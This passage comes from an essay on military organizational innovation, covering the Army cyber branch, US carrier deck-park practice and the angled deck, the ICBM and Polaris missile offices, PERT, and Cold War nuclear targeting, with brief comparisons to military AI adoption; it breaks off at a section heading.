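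Lonergan and Snyder credit a small group of officers and civilians whom they call *culture entrepreneurs*, people who deliberately combine old and new ideas to change an organization's culture. Most were officers on the fringes of the signal corps, military intelligence, and the information and space specialities. They sought any posting close to cyber work, and many went on to teach or do research at West Point, the Army's officer academy. They were writing in favour of a cyber branch as early as 2009. They were a network spread across many subunits, not a single subunit.

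When General Alexander asked the Army in 2010 to send its cyber forces, the Army had none, and people there did not know what he meant, according to Colonel Andrew Hall, a later director of the Army Cyber Institute. The memorandum that set up the branch four years later gave few details, but the entrepreneurs had spent those years preparing answers.

They presented cyber work as combat, describing operators as manoeuvring and firing in cyberspace. They wanted the branch called "Cyber" rather than "Cyber Corps" because "Corps" reminded people of support branches such as the signal corps. Without being asked, West Point staff designed a badge with crossed lightning bolts, echoing the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons. The branch got the number 17, between aviation and special forces. Some officers proposed a cyber version of Ranger School, the Army's gruelling leadership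 course.

The entrepreneurs also wanted to adopt some habits of civilian hackers, but these conflicted with Army customs. Hackers respect technical skill more than rank and expect to learn by breaking things. The entrepreneurs wanted junior experts to be able to contradict colonels, and certain jobs to go to the best person regardless of rank. They wanted people to be able to write code for 25 years without a promotion board treating it as failure. They thought physical endurance mattered much less than it did in the infantry. One early cyber officer recalled that a brigade commander began selecting leaders with a test of physical and mental exhaustion that the staff called the "hunger games". Some of the people who had helped build the unit had to qualify again.

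The entrepreneurs won nearly all the symbolic changes they wanted but few of the changes to personnel rules. The Army classed cyber with the combat arms and wrote cyberspace into its doctrine as part of manoeuvre and fires. But central boards still decide promotions, often without anyone from the candidate's branch, and good technical officers eventually have to move to command posts to keep rising. Lonergan and Snyder conclude that the new cyber culture is poorly integrated with the rest of the Army. They report problems with morale and retention, and they worry that isolated experts will produce operations that don't fit the wider campaign. The founders' influence has faded, and Colonel Gregory Conti, one of the most prominent, told them he was pessimistic that the Army could accommodate a thriving cyber community.

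The other services had faced the same request and made different choices. On 1 November 2009 about 43,000 enlisted airmen and 8,800 civilians in the Air Force changed from communications to "cyberspace support", according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. More than 3,000 officers followed in April 2010. White, quoted by Lonergan and Snyder, calls the new Air Force career field a "semantic rebranding". The Air Force chose communications staff partly because its combat command would not give up its electronic warfare specialists and its intelligence agency would not give up its people, while communications officers were keen to improve their standing. The Navy created no dedicated career field for cyber operations until Congress pressed it to, nearly a decade after the Army's decision.

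The outcome of the Army case fits White's theory. The entrepreneurs imagined an alternative to their old branches, which is more than the theory might lead one to expect. But they succeeded when they borrowed the infantry's language, and failed to get the infantry's successors to promote people differently. Much of the evidence comes from the founders' own writings and interviews with them, and founders tend to remember their own part best. Lonergan and Snyder chose the case because it was unusual, and present it as a way to develop a theory rather than test one.

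Supporters of a separate cyber service, modeled on the Space Force, still complain about the problem the entrepreneurs tried to solve. Defense News' *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (2026) argues that the armed forces still treat cyberspace as a secondary supporting function. Lonergan and Snyder think a new service might allow a culture better suited to the work, but could also carry the existing dysfunction into a new organization.

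### Threats, rivalry and orders from above

The threat of attack can't explain why the services chose three different career systems, because they all faced much the same attackers. Attacks on American networks did grow steadily, and the break-ins of 1998 and 2008 clearly hastened the creation of joint headquarters. But Lonergan and Snyder point out that earlier alarms had produced little change. And people already campaigning for better computer security raised some of the alarms. The 1997 exercise included hacking because General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, proposed it. He had previously run the Air Force's intelligence agency and had struggled for years to get other commanders to take computer security seriously.

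Rivalry between the services explains some of the Army's urgency, since its leaders felt that the Air Force was ahead, but it does not explain the crossed lightning bolts or the arguments about promotion. Rivalry inside a service is a more serious problem for White's theory. In 2009 the Army's intelligence command and its network command both lobbied for the new cyber mission, which would bring money and a third star for the commander. The network command lost, partly because others thought it was not focused enough on threats. It had reportedly been inconsistent about fixing vulnerabilities, probably because fixes can interrupt the service it was there to provide. That looks like past work narrowing a unit's view of its job. But an officer might write the same memos whether he favored his unit's approach because he couldn't picture another or because he wanted the third star. White's theory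 includes bargaining, so it can allow for some ambition, but its distinctive claim is about what people fail to consider, which is harder to document.

Orders from above mattered a great deal. A defence secretary created Cyber Command, and in late 2012 the Pentagon approved a standard force of 133 teams for it, with 6,187 posts and the same 42 kinds of job for every service. According to Warner, 68 of those teams were for protecting networks, so defence did not lose out in headcount once headquarters decided the numbers, even if patching still had less prestige. The services had far more freedom over careers, and took different approaches until Congress intervened in the Navy's case. This contrast is some of the better evidence for White's point about guidance. The services worked to a common standard when headquarters set one, and otherwise their own histories shaped what they did.

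The remaining objection is that the status of cyber work came from the work itself. Breaking into foreign computers is a lot like signals intelligence, and Americans can legally do it almost only in the military, while patching is the same job in an army as in a bank. Any armed force might therefore give attackers more prestige, whichever unit got to the technology first. The Air Force came close to testing this in 2010, when it turned its communications officers into cyberspace officers and put them in an operational career field. In a later survey, officers in the field still objected to spending their time on support and maintenance, and one complained that calling everything "operations" hurt their credibility. This suggests that the low status came from the task at least as much as from the unit that used to do it.

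## How working routines became equipment and careers: aircraft carriers

American cyber units built on habits from older professions in their own services. The crew of USS Langley, the first American aircraft carrier, started with procedures copied from the British, found them too slow and replaced most of them between 1925 and 1928. Their new way of moving aircraft around a deck later affected the size of American air groups, the aircraft the Navy ordered and the way its carriers fought. People counted and timed much of what changed, so cause and effect are easier to trace than in the cyber case.

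### Six aircraft in the air

On aircraft carriers in the early 1920s, planes took off and landed on the same strip of deck, and British procedure required the strip to be empty for every landing. Deckhands had to move each plane to a lift and send it below before the next pilot could land, while the other planes circled overhead, burning fuel.

According to *Carrier Operations Part 3* (2025), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, planes landed on Langley about three and a half minutes apart. At that rate, the sixth pilot landed about 17.5 minutes after the first. At 90 seconds per landing, the twelfth could land 16.5 minutes after the first.

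Langley was slow even by the standards of the day. It was a converted coal ship without a proper hangar, so aircraft stood on the old main deck underneath the new flight deck. Even at its lowest point the lift sat about three feet above the main deck, so the crew had to hoist each plane onto it with a crane, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*. For three years after the ship entered service in 1922, it had no regular squadrons. The Navy used it to test equipment and train pilots, as MacDonald recounts in *Langley, Lex and Sara*.

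Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925, with Langley as his flagship. He was an authority on battleship gunnery and had commanded the same ship when it carried coal. His only aviation training was an observers' course, which taught senior officers about flying without making them pilots. But he had just run the tactics department at the Naval War College. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) explains that war games there had persuaded him that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could keep aloft. *Midway* (Wildenberg, 2005) reports that he was surprised to find that Langley had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once.

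In San Diego, Reeves gave his pilots a lecture that became known as the "Thousand and One Questions". He told them that they had no coordinated tactics, and went through what nobody yet knew about making a ship and its aircraft useful to the fleet. He said they would have to "become a school" before they could "become an air force" (quoted in the magazine Sea History, 2022).

### The barrier and the deck park

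Langley already had wires across its deck to stop landing aircraft. Reeves and the ship's officers divided the rest of the work among specialised teams, each with one job and a jersey of its own colour. One man freed the plane from the wire, a team pushed it forward, and others refuelled and checked it.

Leaving aircraft on the flight deck saved more time. Deckhands could park each plane near the bow after it landed instead of waiting for the lift. But a plane that missed the wires would then run into the parked ones and the people working on them, so the crew stretched a wire rope barrier between the landing area and the parked aircraft. When a plane caught a wire, they lowered the barrier and the pilot taxied over it. A plane that missed ran into the rope and usually damaged its propeller, which the crew considered acceptable. On 16 June 1926 the Bureau of Aeronautics, the Navy's aviation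 office in Washington, reported that the barrier had protected the parked planes, according to a chronology on HistoryCentral. The Naval Gazing post gives the new landing interval as 90 seconds or less.

In the table, the one-day record comes from Sea History, the launch time from the Naval History and Heritage Command, and the other figures from Wildenberg.

| Date | What Langley's crew managed |
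|---|---|
| Before October 1925 | 6 aircraft in the air at once |
| February 1926 | 16 in the air at once |
| August 1926 | 127 launches and landings in one day |
| February 1927 | 22 in the air at once |
| April 1928 | 42 aircraft aboard, 36 of them on the flight deck |
| Spring 1928 | 35 aircraft launched in seven minutes |

The Navy had originally expected Langley to carry about a dozen aircraft, but the ship later took 42 to sea. Parking planes on deck was one reason for the increase. A shipyard had also enlarged the flight deck shortly before Langley sailed with the 42, and wheel brakes, which arrived in the late 1920s, let crews pack planes closer together. But the number in the air had already nearly quadrupled by early 1927, before the shipyard enlarged the deck.

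On the day of the record in August 1926, the ship was pitching in bad weather, and two officers under Reeves, the air officer Marc Mitscher and the commander of the fighter squadron, had doubts about flying. Reeves went ahead anyway. An officer of that squadron recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Spreads Its Golden Wings* (1961) that a steady training schedule had produced good results but no miracles. The new practice was local, since nobody in Washington had prescribed it, but the pilots and deckhands were still following their commander's orders.

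### From the deck to ships, aircraft and careers

Langley was the Navy's only carrier until late 1927, so every American carrier pilot before then trained on it. It remained the main training ship after the much larger Lexington and Saratoga arrived, because neither could enter San Diego's shallow harbour. That probably explains why the deck park spread so easily. Pilots and deck crews took it with them to the new ships, and no other American carrier had developed a rival method.

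The designers of Lexington and Saratoga had not planned to park planes on the flight deck. MacDonald quotes a draftsman who in 1922 was working from a vague idea that each ship should carry 100 planes, two-thirds in the hangar and the rest in reserve storage. In January 1929 Saratoga launched 83 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal, more than any carrier had launched before. Van Tol writes that work on the first three American carriers, Langley, Lexington and Saratoga, fed directly into the design of the Essex class, the large carriers the United States built during the Second World War.

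Langley's construction may have helped by chance. The Naval Gazing post suggests that crews probably lost little by leaving planes on the flight deck, because the old main deck was open at the sides and gave hardly any shelter. By the time the Navy had ships with real hangars, its officers considered deck parking normal and accepted the weather damage.

Larger air groups also changed tactics. In the early 1930s Lexington and Saratoga often fought each other in the Navy's annual exercises, called Fleet Problems, and the carrier that struck first repeatedly won. By the middle of the decade American officers took it for granted that a carrier's job was to find and destroy the enemy's flight decks. Wildenberg calls this an unwritten doctrine. It was a de facto norm for about five years before the Navy codified it in 1941, and during that time it influenced what the Navy bought. The Bureau of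 Aeronautics developed the scout bomber, a type unique to the US Navy, which could both search for an enemy carrier and attack it. On the eve of the war an American carrier had 72 aircraft on average, half of them scout bombers. Each of these commitments made the others more worthwhile, as the model of increasing returns would predict.

The career rules have a different history. On 24 June 1926 Congress reserved the command of aircraft carriers for officers who had qualified as naval aviators or observers. It was acting on the recommendations of the Morrow Board, an aviation inquiry that President Coolidge had set up. By then Reeves had been in his post for eight months and the report on the barrier was eight days old, so the deck park can't explain the law. Better explanations are naval pilots' frustration over their careers and lack of commands, which the Naval History and Heritage Command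 describes, and Army General Billy Mitchell's public campaign for a separate air force.

But the law did protect the practices the pilots were building. A young officer could now take up flying and still hope to command a large ship, and every carrier would have a captain who knew something about aircraft. The rule is still in force in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, although a 1970 amendment replaced the observers with naval flight officers, who crew aircraft without piloting them. Aviators took much longer to reach the top ranks. Edwards, in a history of American carrier doctrine, counts only two career aviators among the Navy's admirals at the time of Pearl Harbor. Others, such as William Halsey, had taken up flying late, often to advance their careers.

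### Britain and Japan kept their aircraft below

Britain invented the aircraft carrier and began the 1920s well ahead. But in April 1918 it had merged its naval and army flyers into the Royal Air Force (RAF), which controlled the aircraft on British carriers until 1937. The RAF had based its case for being a separate service on strategic bombing, and specialising in ships did not usually lead to promotion for its pilots. RAF officers also thought that any ground staff could work on a flight deck without special training, according to the Naval Gazing post. British carriers did not have arresting wires as standard until the mid-1930s.

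The Royal Navy had little reason to look for ways to fit more aircraft on a deck because it was unlikely to get more. Van Tol notes that the RAF would have had to supply them from its own budget and consistently opposed any increase in carrier capacity. The Navy also couldn't afford to replace its early carriers, and their limits affected the design of its aircraft and its ideas about how to use them. Van Tol argues that the Navy was therefore stuck drawing the wrong conclusions from unsuitable ships.

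According to Edwards, by 1941 the United States had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier, while Britain had one for every 1,430 tons. Edwards attributes the difference to American engines and aircraft built specially for carriers, but deck parking must also account for some of it.

By the summer of 1945, British carriers in the Pacific had changed their practice and routinely parked aircraft on deck, and most of those aircraft were American designs (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles 2011, *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*). The change took a world war, the return of naval flying to the Navy, and an ally with spare aircraft.

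Japan is the better comparison in one respect, because its navy, like the American one, controlled its own aircraft. British advisers helped the Japanese design their first carrier, and an unofficial British mission came to teach naval aviation in 1921. Japan's first two large carriers, Akagi and Kaga, had several stacked flight decks, like the British carriers of the time. Wildenberg thinks the Japanese got the idea from the mission, but his only evidence is the timing and the similarity of the ships. The arrangement worked so badly that the Japanese navy had to rebuild both ships in the mid-1930s.

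The Japanese never adopted the deck park. They stored and prepared aircraft in the hangar, so its size determined the size of the air group, which averaged 63 planes. An American aviator who watched landings on a Japanese carrier in 1940 reported that they were much slower than Saratoga's. Even a navy that controlled its own aircraft evidently did not arrive at the American method unless somebody tried it.

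Japan's aviators had a new career path, a Naval Aviation Department and a culture of hard training and experiment, according to Tsukamoto's *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (2016). But the Japanese navy funded personnel only after approving its procurement budget, and it was committed to promoting Naval Academy graduates as far as captain. Tsukamoto argues that these two practices kept aviators under-represented. Even so, the Japanese were ahead in using several carriers together. In December 1941, six carriers launched 183 aircraft in eight minutes to attack Pearl Harbor. According to Edwards, the US Navy had no comparable unified command of its carriers until 1943.

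### How much came from below

Headquarters was involved from the beginning. In 1919, the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, recommended Langley's conversion. In January 1925, nine months before Reeves took command, a special board under the Chief of Naval Operations recommended, according to HistoryCentral, building carriers up to the limits set by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

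The Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, was itself a central office. Its powers covered requirements for new aircraft, the aviation budget, pilot training and, to some degree, pilot promotion (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, 2011). Rear Admiral William Moffett ran it from its founding until his death in 1933. He sent Reeves to Langley to test the ideas from the war games, protected him from interference, and deliberately accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training. The War College then used what the crews learned to improve the rules of its games, and the General Board held hearings at which officers and engineers argued over the evidence for each new ship design.

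This makes it hard to describe the deck park as a rebellion, or even as something headquarters failed to notice. But the Bureau, the General Board and the War College already existed during Langley's first three years, when the ship never had more than six planes in the air. Headquarters provided the ship, the money, the protection and a good question, and people working on the deck found the answer after a new commander pushed them to. In this case, the gap in guidance, which is the first step in the chain from local practice to central policy, was largely deliberate.

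Reeves's squadrons had much less influence over what carriers were for. *First Carrier to the Fleet* (Bamford, 2022) describes the fleet exercise of early 1926, in which Reeves set out to prove that cautious admirals were wasting the ship. His fourteen planes flew for 116 hours, sent 174 reports of enemy ships, and carried out the first mock bombing attack on a warship in a Fleet Problem. Supporters of aviation then played the attack down in the official summary and wrote that carrier planes should mainly attack other aircraft. The aviators did not want to alarm the battleship admirals, who still dominated the Navy, and they knew that their planes could not yet carry bombs heavy enough to hurt an armoured ship.

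Reeves could change within months where Langley parked its planes, because nobody's career depended on it. The Navy argued for much longer about whether carriers should stay close to the battleships, since that concerned the whole service. Japanese aircraft settled the argument by putting the American battleships out of action at Pearl Harbor.

### The case for distributed learning

In *Learning to Fly*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, retired vice admiral Lewis (2026) argues that how a service organised its learning mattered more than how strongly it believed in aircraft. In the US Army, knowledge about air power stayed with a small group of advocates around Mitchell. The Army reacted to them defensively and eventually court-martialled Mitchell. In Britain, the knowledge stayed inside the RAF, which learned a great deal about its own priorities and little about the Royal Navy's. The US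 Navy spread the learning across squadrons, carrier decks, shipyards, training commands and fleet exercises. Because the knowledge was in procedures and equipment as well as people, it survived when individuals left.

Lewis applies this to AI and cyber forces, and warns that tight central control tends to provoke resistance and cut off feedback from users. But he adds that resources, personalities and strategic circumstances also mattered, and that the Navy balanced local experiment with central coordination.

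His paper is only a few pages long and relies on existing histories of three cases with well-known outcomes. It also uses "centralized" for different situations. Mitchell's circle was a faction that never controlled the Army, while the RAF was an entire service with its own budget. The Bureau of Aeronautics had more central power over naval aviation than Mitchell had over the Army's. Britain's trouble may have come less from centralization than from separating the organization that chose the aircraft from the one that had to fight with them at sea.

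### Jets and the angled deck

By 1945 the Americans had been landing aircraft at one end of the deck while others were parked at the other end for almost twenty years. Jets made this arrangement dangerous. They landed faster than propeller aircraft, and their pilots had to keep the engine at power instead of cutting it just before touching down. A jet that missed the wires would hit the barrier hard, and a row of fuelled aircraft was parked behind that barrier.

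American engineers set out to build a better barrier, a problem that Hone and colleagues describe as the most pressing at the Navy's aviation laboratories for two years after the war. The British had begun more broadly, in the winter of 1944–45, when a committee of senior Royal Navy officers concluded that most carrier aircraft would soon be jets and that the ships would have to change to suit them. Engineers at Farnborough, the government's aircraft research centre, first tried landing jets without wheels on a rubber carpet laid over inflated tubes. The first landing, in December 1947, nearly killed the test pilot, Eric Brown, but he went on to make about forty more. The scheme failed because it left very little room to line up aircraft for take-off.

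In August 1951 Captain Dennis Cambell proposed angling the landing strip to the left, off the side of the ship. A pilot who missed the wires could then take off again and try another landing, with no parked aircraft in the way. That summer one of his officers, Nick Goodhart, worked out how to guide pilots down with a mirror and a light. As long as the pilot kept the ball of light in the middle of the mirror, the plane was descending at the right angle.

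Jets also accelerated slowly and needed a strong push to take off. In 1938 a British engineer had patented a catapult in which steam drove a piston along a slotted tube, and by 1951 the Royal Navy was launching aircraft with it. American catapult designers knew about it but preferred their own explosive and hydraulic designs. They doubted that it could handle the steam pressure on American ships, which was 600 pounds per square inch instead of 350. Trials in the United States in 1952 showed that it could, and the Chief of Naval Operations forced the Bureau of Aeronautics to adopt it.

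Old habits played some part in the American delay. Harold Buell, who commanded a fighter squadron in the early trials, recalled that the Navy's test centre did not support the angled deck at first because the initial proposal, a four-degree angle, would have drastically cut the number of aircraft on deck during flight operations. Reeves had taught the Navy to use that number as its standard. An eight-degree angle won enough support for further tests.

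Hone and colleagues put more weight on other causes. The Navy's leaders were preoccupied with proving that carriers could deliver nuclear weapons and with fighting the new Air Force over that mission. The institutions through which the Navy had learned had also weakened. In their longer study, Hone and colleagues describe how a wartime reorganization took most policy-making away from the Bureau of Aeronautics, while the General Board and the War College lost much of their influence. Nobody had a place to discuss everything jets would mean for carriers. Hone and colleagues also say luck may have played a part, since the British happened to have the right people in the right jobs.

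The delay was also brief. Cambell mentioned his idea to visiting American officers in September 1951. By the spring of 1952 American pilots were testing an angled strip painted on the deck of USS Midway, and in January 1953 they landed on a ship rebuilt with an angled deck. USS Forrestal, commissioned in October 1955, had the angled deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, about seven months after Britain's new HMS Ark Royal entered service with all three. The change was much easier for the Americans because they had plenty of money and close friends in the Royal Navy, and because they could keep the deck park, which the angled deck made safer.

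### Carriers and AI

In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, an opinion article from August 2023, Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the comparison with AI holds best for the way the Navy learned. With Japan in mind as its opponent, the Navy tested ideas from war games in realistic exercises at sea, then examined the results rigorously. Moffett also made sure that aviators could rise to senior commands, so that people who understood the technology would eventually make decisions about it. Daniels doubts that enough of today's defence leaders know AI that well.

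The comparison is weaker because AI is not a single platform. A carrier belongs to one service and fights in one kind of place, while AI includes navigation, image recognition, decision support and language processing. Daniels points out that an application that works in one setting may not work in another. For five years, every American carrier pilot trained on the same deck, and Reeves could judge progress by counting planes in the air. Units using AI have no shared platform, and a team that summarizes intelligence reports has no equally simple measure of progress, so these units are more likely to develop many different local norms than a single one.

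Responsibility for AI is also divided differently than it was for naval aviation. Moffett's bureau set the requirements for aircraft and trained their pilots. When Daniels wrote, the office leading on AI was at the Pentagon's policy level, while the services were going to build most of the applications.

Daniels also objects that private firms, not the armed forces, lead AI development. This differs from the interwar years only in degree, because the Navy bought most of its aircraft from companies such as Curtiss and Douglas, and commercial aviation often adopted new technology faster than the armed forces. But those companies were competing to build carrier planes that the Bureau had specified. Most AI models have millions of other users, and a military unit that has worked out careful routines for one model may have to start again when the supplier releases the next version.

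## How project offices and war planners got ahead of national policy: nuclear missiles

Reeves's pilots gained from every improvement the crew made on Langley's deck. The officers who ran the US Air Force after the Second World War had less to gain from the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), an uncrewed rocket that carries a warhead to another continent. They had built their careers on bombers, which a working missile might replace. They were the first to control the new technology, and they held it back for several years.

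### The bomber pilots and the ICBM

Beard (1976), in *Developing the ICBM*, blames much of the delay on the Air Force's attachment to bombers. In 1947 the service cancelled its only intercontinental ballistic missile project, at the aircraft company Convair, and did not start another until 1951. Meanwhile it kept spending on Snark and Navaho, winged missiles that flew like pilotless aircraft.

The Air Force also guarded its missile mission against the other services. In March 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made it responsible for long-range strategic missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* describes an Army memo left behind after a 1951 meeting. Its author was pleased to think that an Air Force without missiles would become "another Transportation Corps in 15 or 20 years". That year the Air Force gave its missiles aircraft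 designations, and the Atlas ICBM was designated the XB-65, as an experimental bomber.

The strongest supporters of bombers worked at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers under General Curtis LeMay. In March 1953 LeMay's deputy, General Thomas Power, wrote to Air Force headquarters that better manned aircraft should always be a priority, "regardless of the missile program", according to *White vs. LeMay* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

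But the pilots also had a good technical case. Early atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective only within about half a mile, so a missile would have had to carry that weight and land closer to its target than any guidance system of the day allowed. In 1947 Power predicted that only subsonic bombers would do long-range bombing for the next ten years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine judges that he was right. But in February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that hydrogen warheads would soon be light and powerful enough for a missile that missed by two or three miles.

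The Air Force acted within months, which suggests that physics explains more of the delay before 1953 than Beard allows. His argument holds up better for the period after 1953. In May 1954 General Thomas White, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, made the ICBM the service's top priority over LeMay's heated objection. The pilots' resistance could not have mattered much until the missile was feasible, and by then White and a few civilians were ready to override it.

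In the summer of 1954 the Air Force went around its existing organization by opening a new office for its missile programme, the Western Development Division, in Inglewood, California, under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever. The office was far from Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and from the Ohio base where the service normally developed aircraft. Schriever gave technical direction of the programme to a young engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, instead of an aircraft manufacturer. He also paid rival contractors to develop the main parts in parallel so that one failure would not stop the whole programme.

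In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority, which according to Air Force/Space Digest helped cut red tape. That November the Defense Department replaced a long series of separate approvals with one annual plan, which went to a committee in the Air Force and another in the defense secretary's office. Schriever thought slow decisions were becoming more dangerous as choices multiplied. *USAF's Missile Program*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributes to him the estimate that decision-makers who once had half a dozen alternatives now sometimes had more than a hundred. Atlas became operational in September 1959, a little over five years after he took charge.

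This case fits poorly with the idea that first users set the norms. The bomber pilots were the established unit, but their preferences lost to those of an office that headquarters had created to develop missiles. An energetic project office also needed support from above. The Army had one in Alabama, which developed the Jupiter missile, but in November 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson barred the Army from operating missiles with a range of more than 200 miles, in the same memorandum that limited its aircraft.

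### The Special Projects Office and its charts

In late 1955 the Navy set up its own missile office, the Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, to build a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could fire more than a thousand miles. Two of the Navy's technical bureaus, Aeronautics and Ordnance, had claims on the work, but the new office kept it away from both. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, gave Raborn a letter that let him call on help from anywhere in the service.

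The office controlled the overall design itself. It had a branch for each main part of the system, such as the missile, the launcher and the navigation equipment. Each branch dealt with its own contractors and had representatives in their factories. Lockheed built the missile, but no company controlled the whole system. The first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960.

*The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) examines how the office protected itself while it did this. *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (Pryce, 2011) sets out the four strategies Sapolsky identified.

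- Differentiation means making a programme look unlike its competitors, so that nobody else can claim its money. Polaris had the advantage that a submarine could hide.
- Co-optation means bringing possible critics inside, for example by giving outside scientists a seat on an advisory committee.
- Moderation means giving up some short-term gains to build lasting support.
- Managerial innovation means adopting new techniques that make an office look uniquely competent, so that outsiders leave it alone.

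The office's best-known managerial innovation was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which it introduced in 1958. Planners draw a project as a network of tasks and ask the engineers for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate of how long each will take. The expected time is the optimistic estimate, plus four times the most likely one, plus the pessimistic one, all divided by six. If the estimates for testing a guidance unit are 4, 6 and 14 weeks, the expected time is 7 weeks. Suppose installing the unit then takes another 3 weeks, while a separate engine test takes 8. The guidance work is the critical path, since any delay there delays the whole project, but the engine test can run up to two weeks late without delaying the project.

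Sapolsky concluded that PERT did as much to keep outsiders from interfering as to manage the work. Visitors saw computers, coloured charts and confident briefers. Laufer (2014) quotes him as saying "it mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", as long as the right people believed in them for a time. The office won its disputes over money and priority, and the comptrollers and auditors stayed away. Laufer adds, from later research by Davies and Hobday, that the engineers did not use PERT to build the system. Pryce's summary gives more ordinary reasons for the success, including a widely accepted strategic need, a competent office and a design that required no fundamental advance in technology.

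Other organizations then copied the charts. In 1962 the Defense Department and NASA, the space agency, issued a joint guide to a version of PERT that also tracked costs, and the method went into management textbooks. Forty years after Sapolsky's book, Engwall (2012) still argued in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* that the method deserved more credit than it had received. With Polaris, headquarters adopted a practice from a successful unit without finding out how far the unit relied on it, whereas anyone could watch Langley's crew park their planes on the deck.

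### How laboratories made missiles accurate

Both missile offices turned to Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a way to steer their missiles. The laboratory specialized in inertial guidance, in which instruments inside the missile measure its acceleration and a computer calculates its speed and position. An enemy cannot jam this kind of guidance because it uses no outside signals. The laboratory's own history, Draper (2023), has one chapter on guiding the Air Force's missiles and another on the Navy's.

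The computer shuts down the engine when the missile reaches the speed that will carry the warhead to its target. After that, the warhead simply falls. At intercontinental range, a speed error of one foot per second at shutdown moves the point of impact by roughly a mile, so accuracy depends largely on the quality of the instruments.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that missile accuracy was not a natural result of technical progress. In his account, Draper's laboratory and a few others believed that gyroscopes would keep improving and persuaded the services to pay for them, which made the prediction come true. Some physicists had doubted that the method could work at all. MacKenzie interviewed 140 people, including guidance engineers, officers and the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger, according to the synopsis at the bookseller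 Powell's.

Accuracy mattered because it determined which strategies were possible. A warhead's effectiveness against a hardened target, such as a missile silo, rises with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield and falls with the square of its miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as increasing the yield eightfold. A country can threaten cities with inaccurate missiles, but it needs accurate ones for counterforce, the strategy of threatening the other side's missiles.

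Air Force officers valued accuracy because they wanted to destroy enemy bombers and missiles. The Navy's Special Projects Office was content for years with missiles suited to cities and other soft targets. In the 1960s it resisted pressure from the defence secretary's staff to make Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, a weapon for attacking enemy nuclear forces. The Navy had no missile accurate enough to attack silos until Trident II entered service in 1990, so a president who wanted to use submarines that way in 1975 could not have done so.

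That does not mean the laboratories set the strategy. Schlesinger pressed from the top for greater accuracy in the 1970s, and MacKenzie argues that policy and technology shaped each other. He also asked whether there was "a sphere of the technical that is genuinely insulated from politics", which Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, takes as the book's central challenge. Even the accuracy figures were open to dispute. American crews tested their missiles by firing them west across the Pacific and never north over the pole, the route to the Soviet Union, so the wartime figures were inferences from other trajectories. Downes, in *Response 9*, written for an MIT class, found it difficult, after reading MacKenzie, to imagine technology as an independent force. That goes too far, since a velocity error of one foot per second makes a missile miss by a mile regardless of who built the gyroscope.

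### Choosing targets under loose guidance

While the project offices built missiles, SAC chose the targets. The historian David Rosenberg described how it did so in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) and again in a paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). He found that from 1945 to 1974 the United States had no detailed national policy on how to use nuclear weapons.

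The United States did have a general policy on nuclear weapons. In 1948 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, set out to decide when and how the country might use atomic weapons. It ended up endorsing a paper that argued against limiting the military's options. The paper had originated in the Air Force, which thus helped to make vague a policy it would later use. The resulting policy, NSC 30, reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president and left the armed forces free to plan as they thought best.

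The Joint Chiefs set target priorities, but SAC's way of attacking made them nearly meaningless in practice. The Chiefs began with Soviet cities and industry. In 1949 they added targets that would slow an invasion of Western Europe, and in August 1950 they gave top priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. In the spring of 1948 SAC had only 35 suitable bombers and poor intelligence on Soviet defences, so it planned to overwhelm them by sending all its bombers at once. By 1955 it had about 1,200 bombers with trained crews, so the shortage that had justified this method was over, but SAC still planned to hit every kind of target at the same time.

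Strategic Air Command (SAC) also calculated how many weapons it needed. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) starts from the command's mission, selects targets, and works out the weapons required from assumptions about SAC's aircraft and their accuracy. Each new airfield on the target list therefore became a reason to build more bombs. Planners kept finding airfields as intelligence improved, and by 1955 they had identified some 960 as possible targets. Between 1959 and 1961, the American stockpile grew from 12,305 weapons to more than 23,000.

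Eisenhower had chances to tighten the guidance. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a graduated policy that would begin by attacking the forces fighting the United States and its allies, and move to an unrestricted offensive only if the enemy launched one. The president preferred the existing wording, under which nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions". Rosenberg thinks he did so because he believed a more terrible prospect would better deter the Soviet Union, and because any visible limit would have helped Democrats in Congress who accused him of weakness.

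In 1957, Army and Navy planners showed that SAC was assigning more weapons to its targets than it needed, and proposed a shorter target list for use if only a quarter of the American force survived a Soviet attack. Both services wanted money for conventional forces, and a shorter list would have helped them get it.

### The first national war plan

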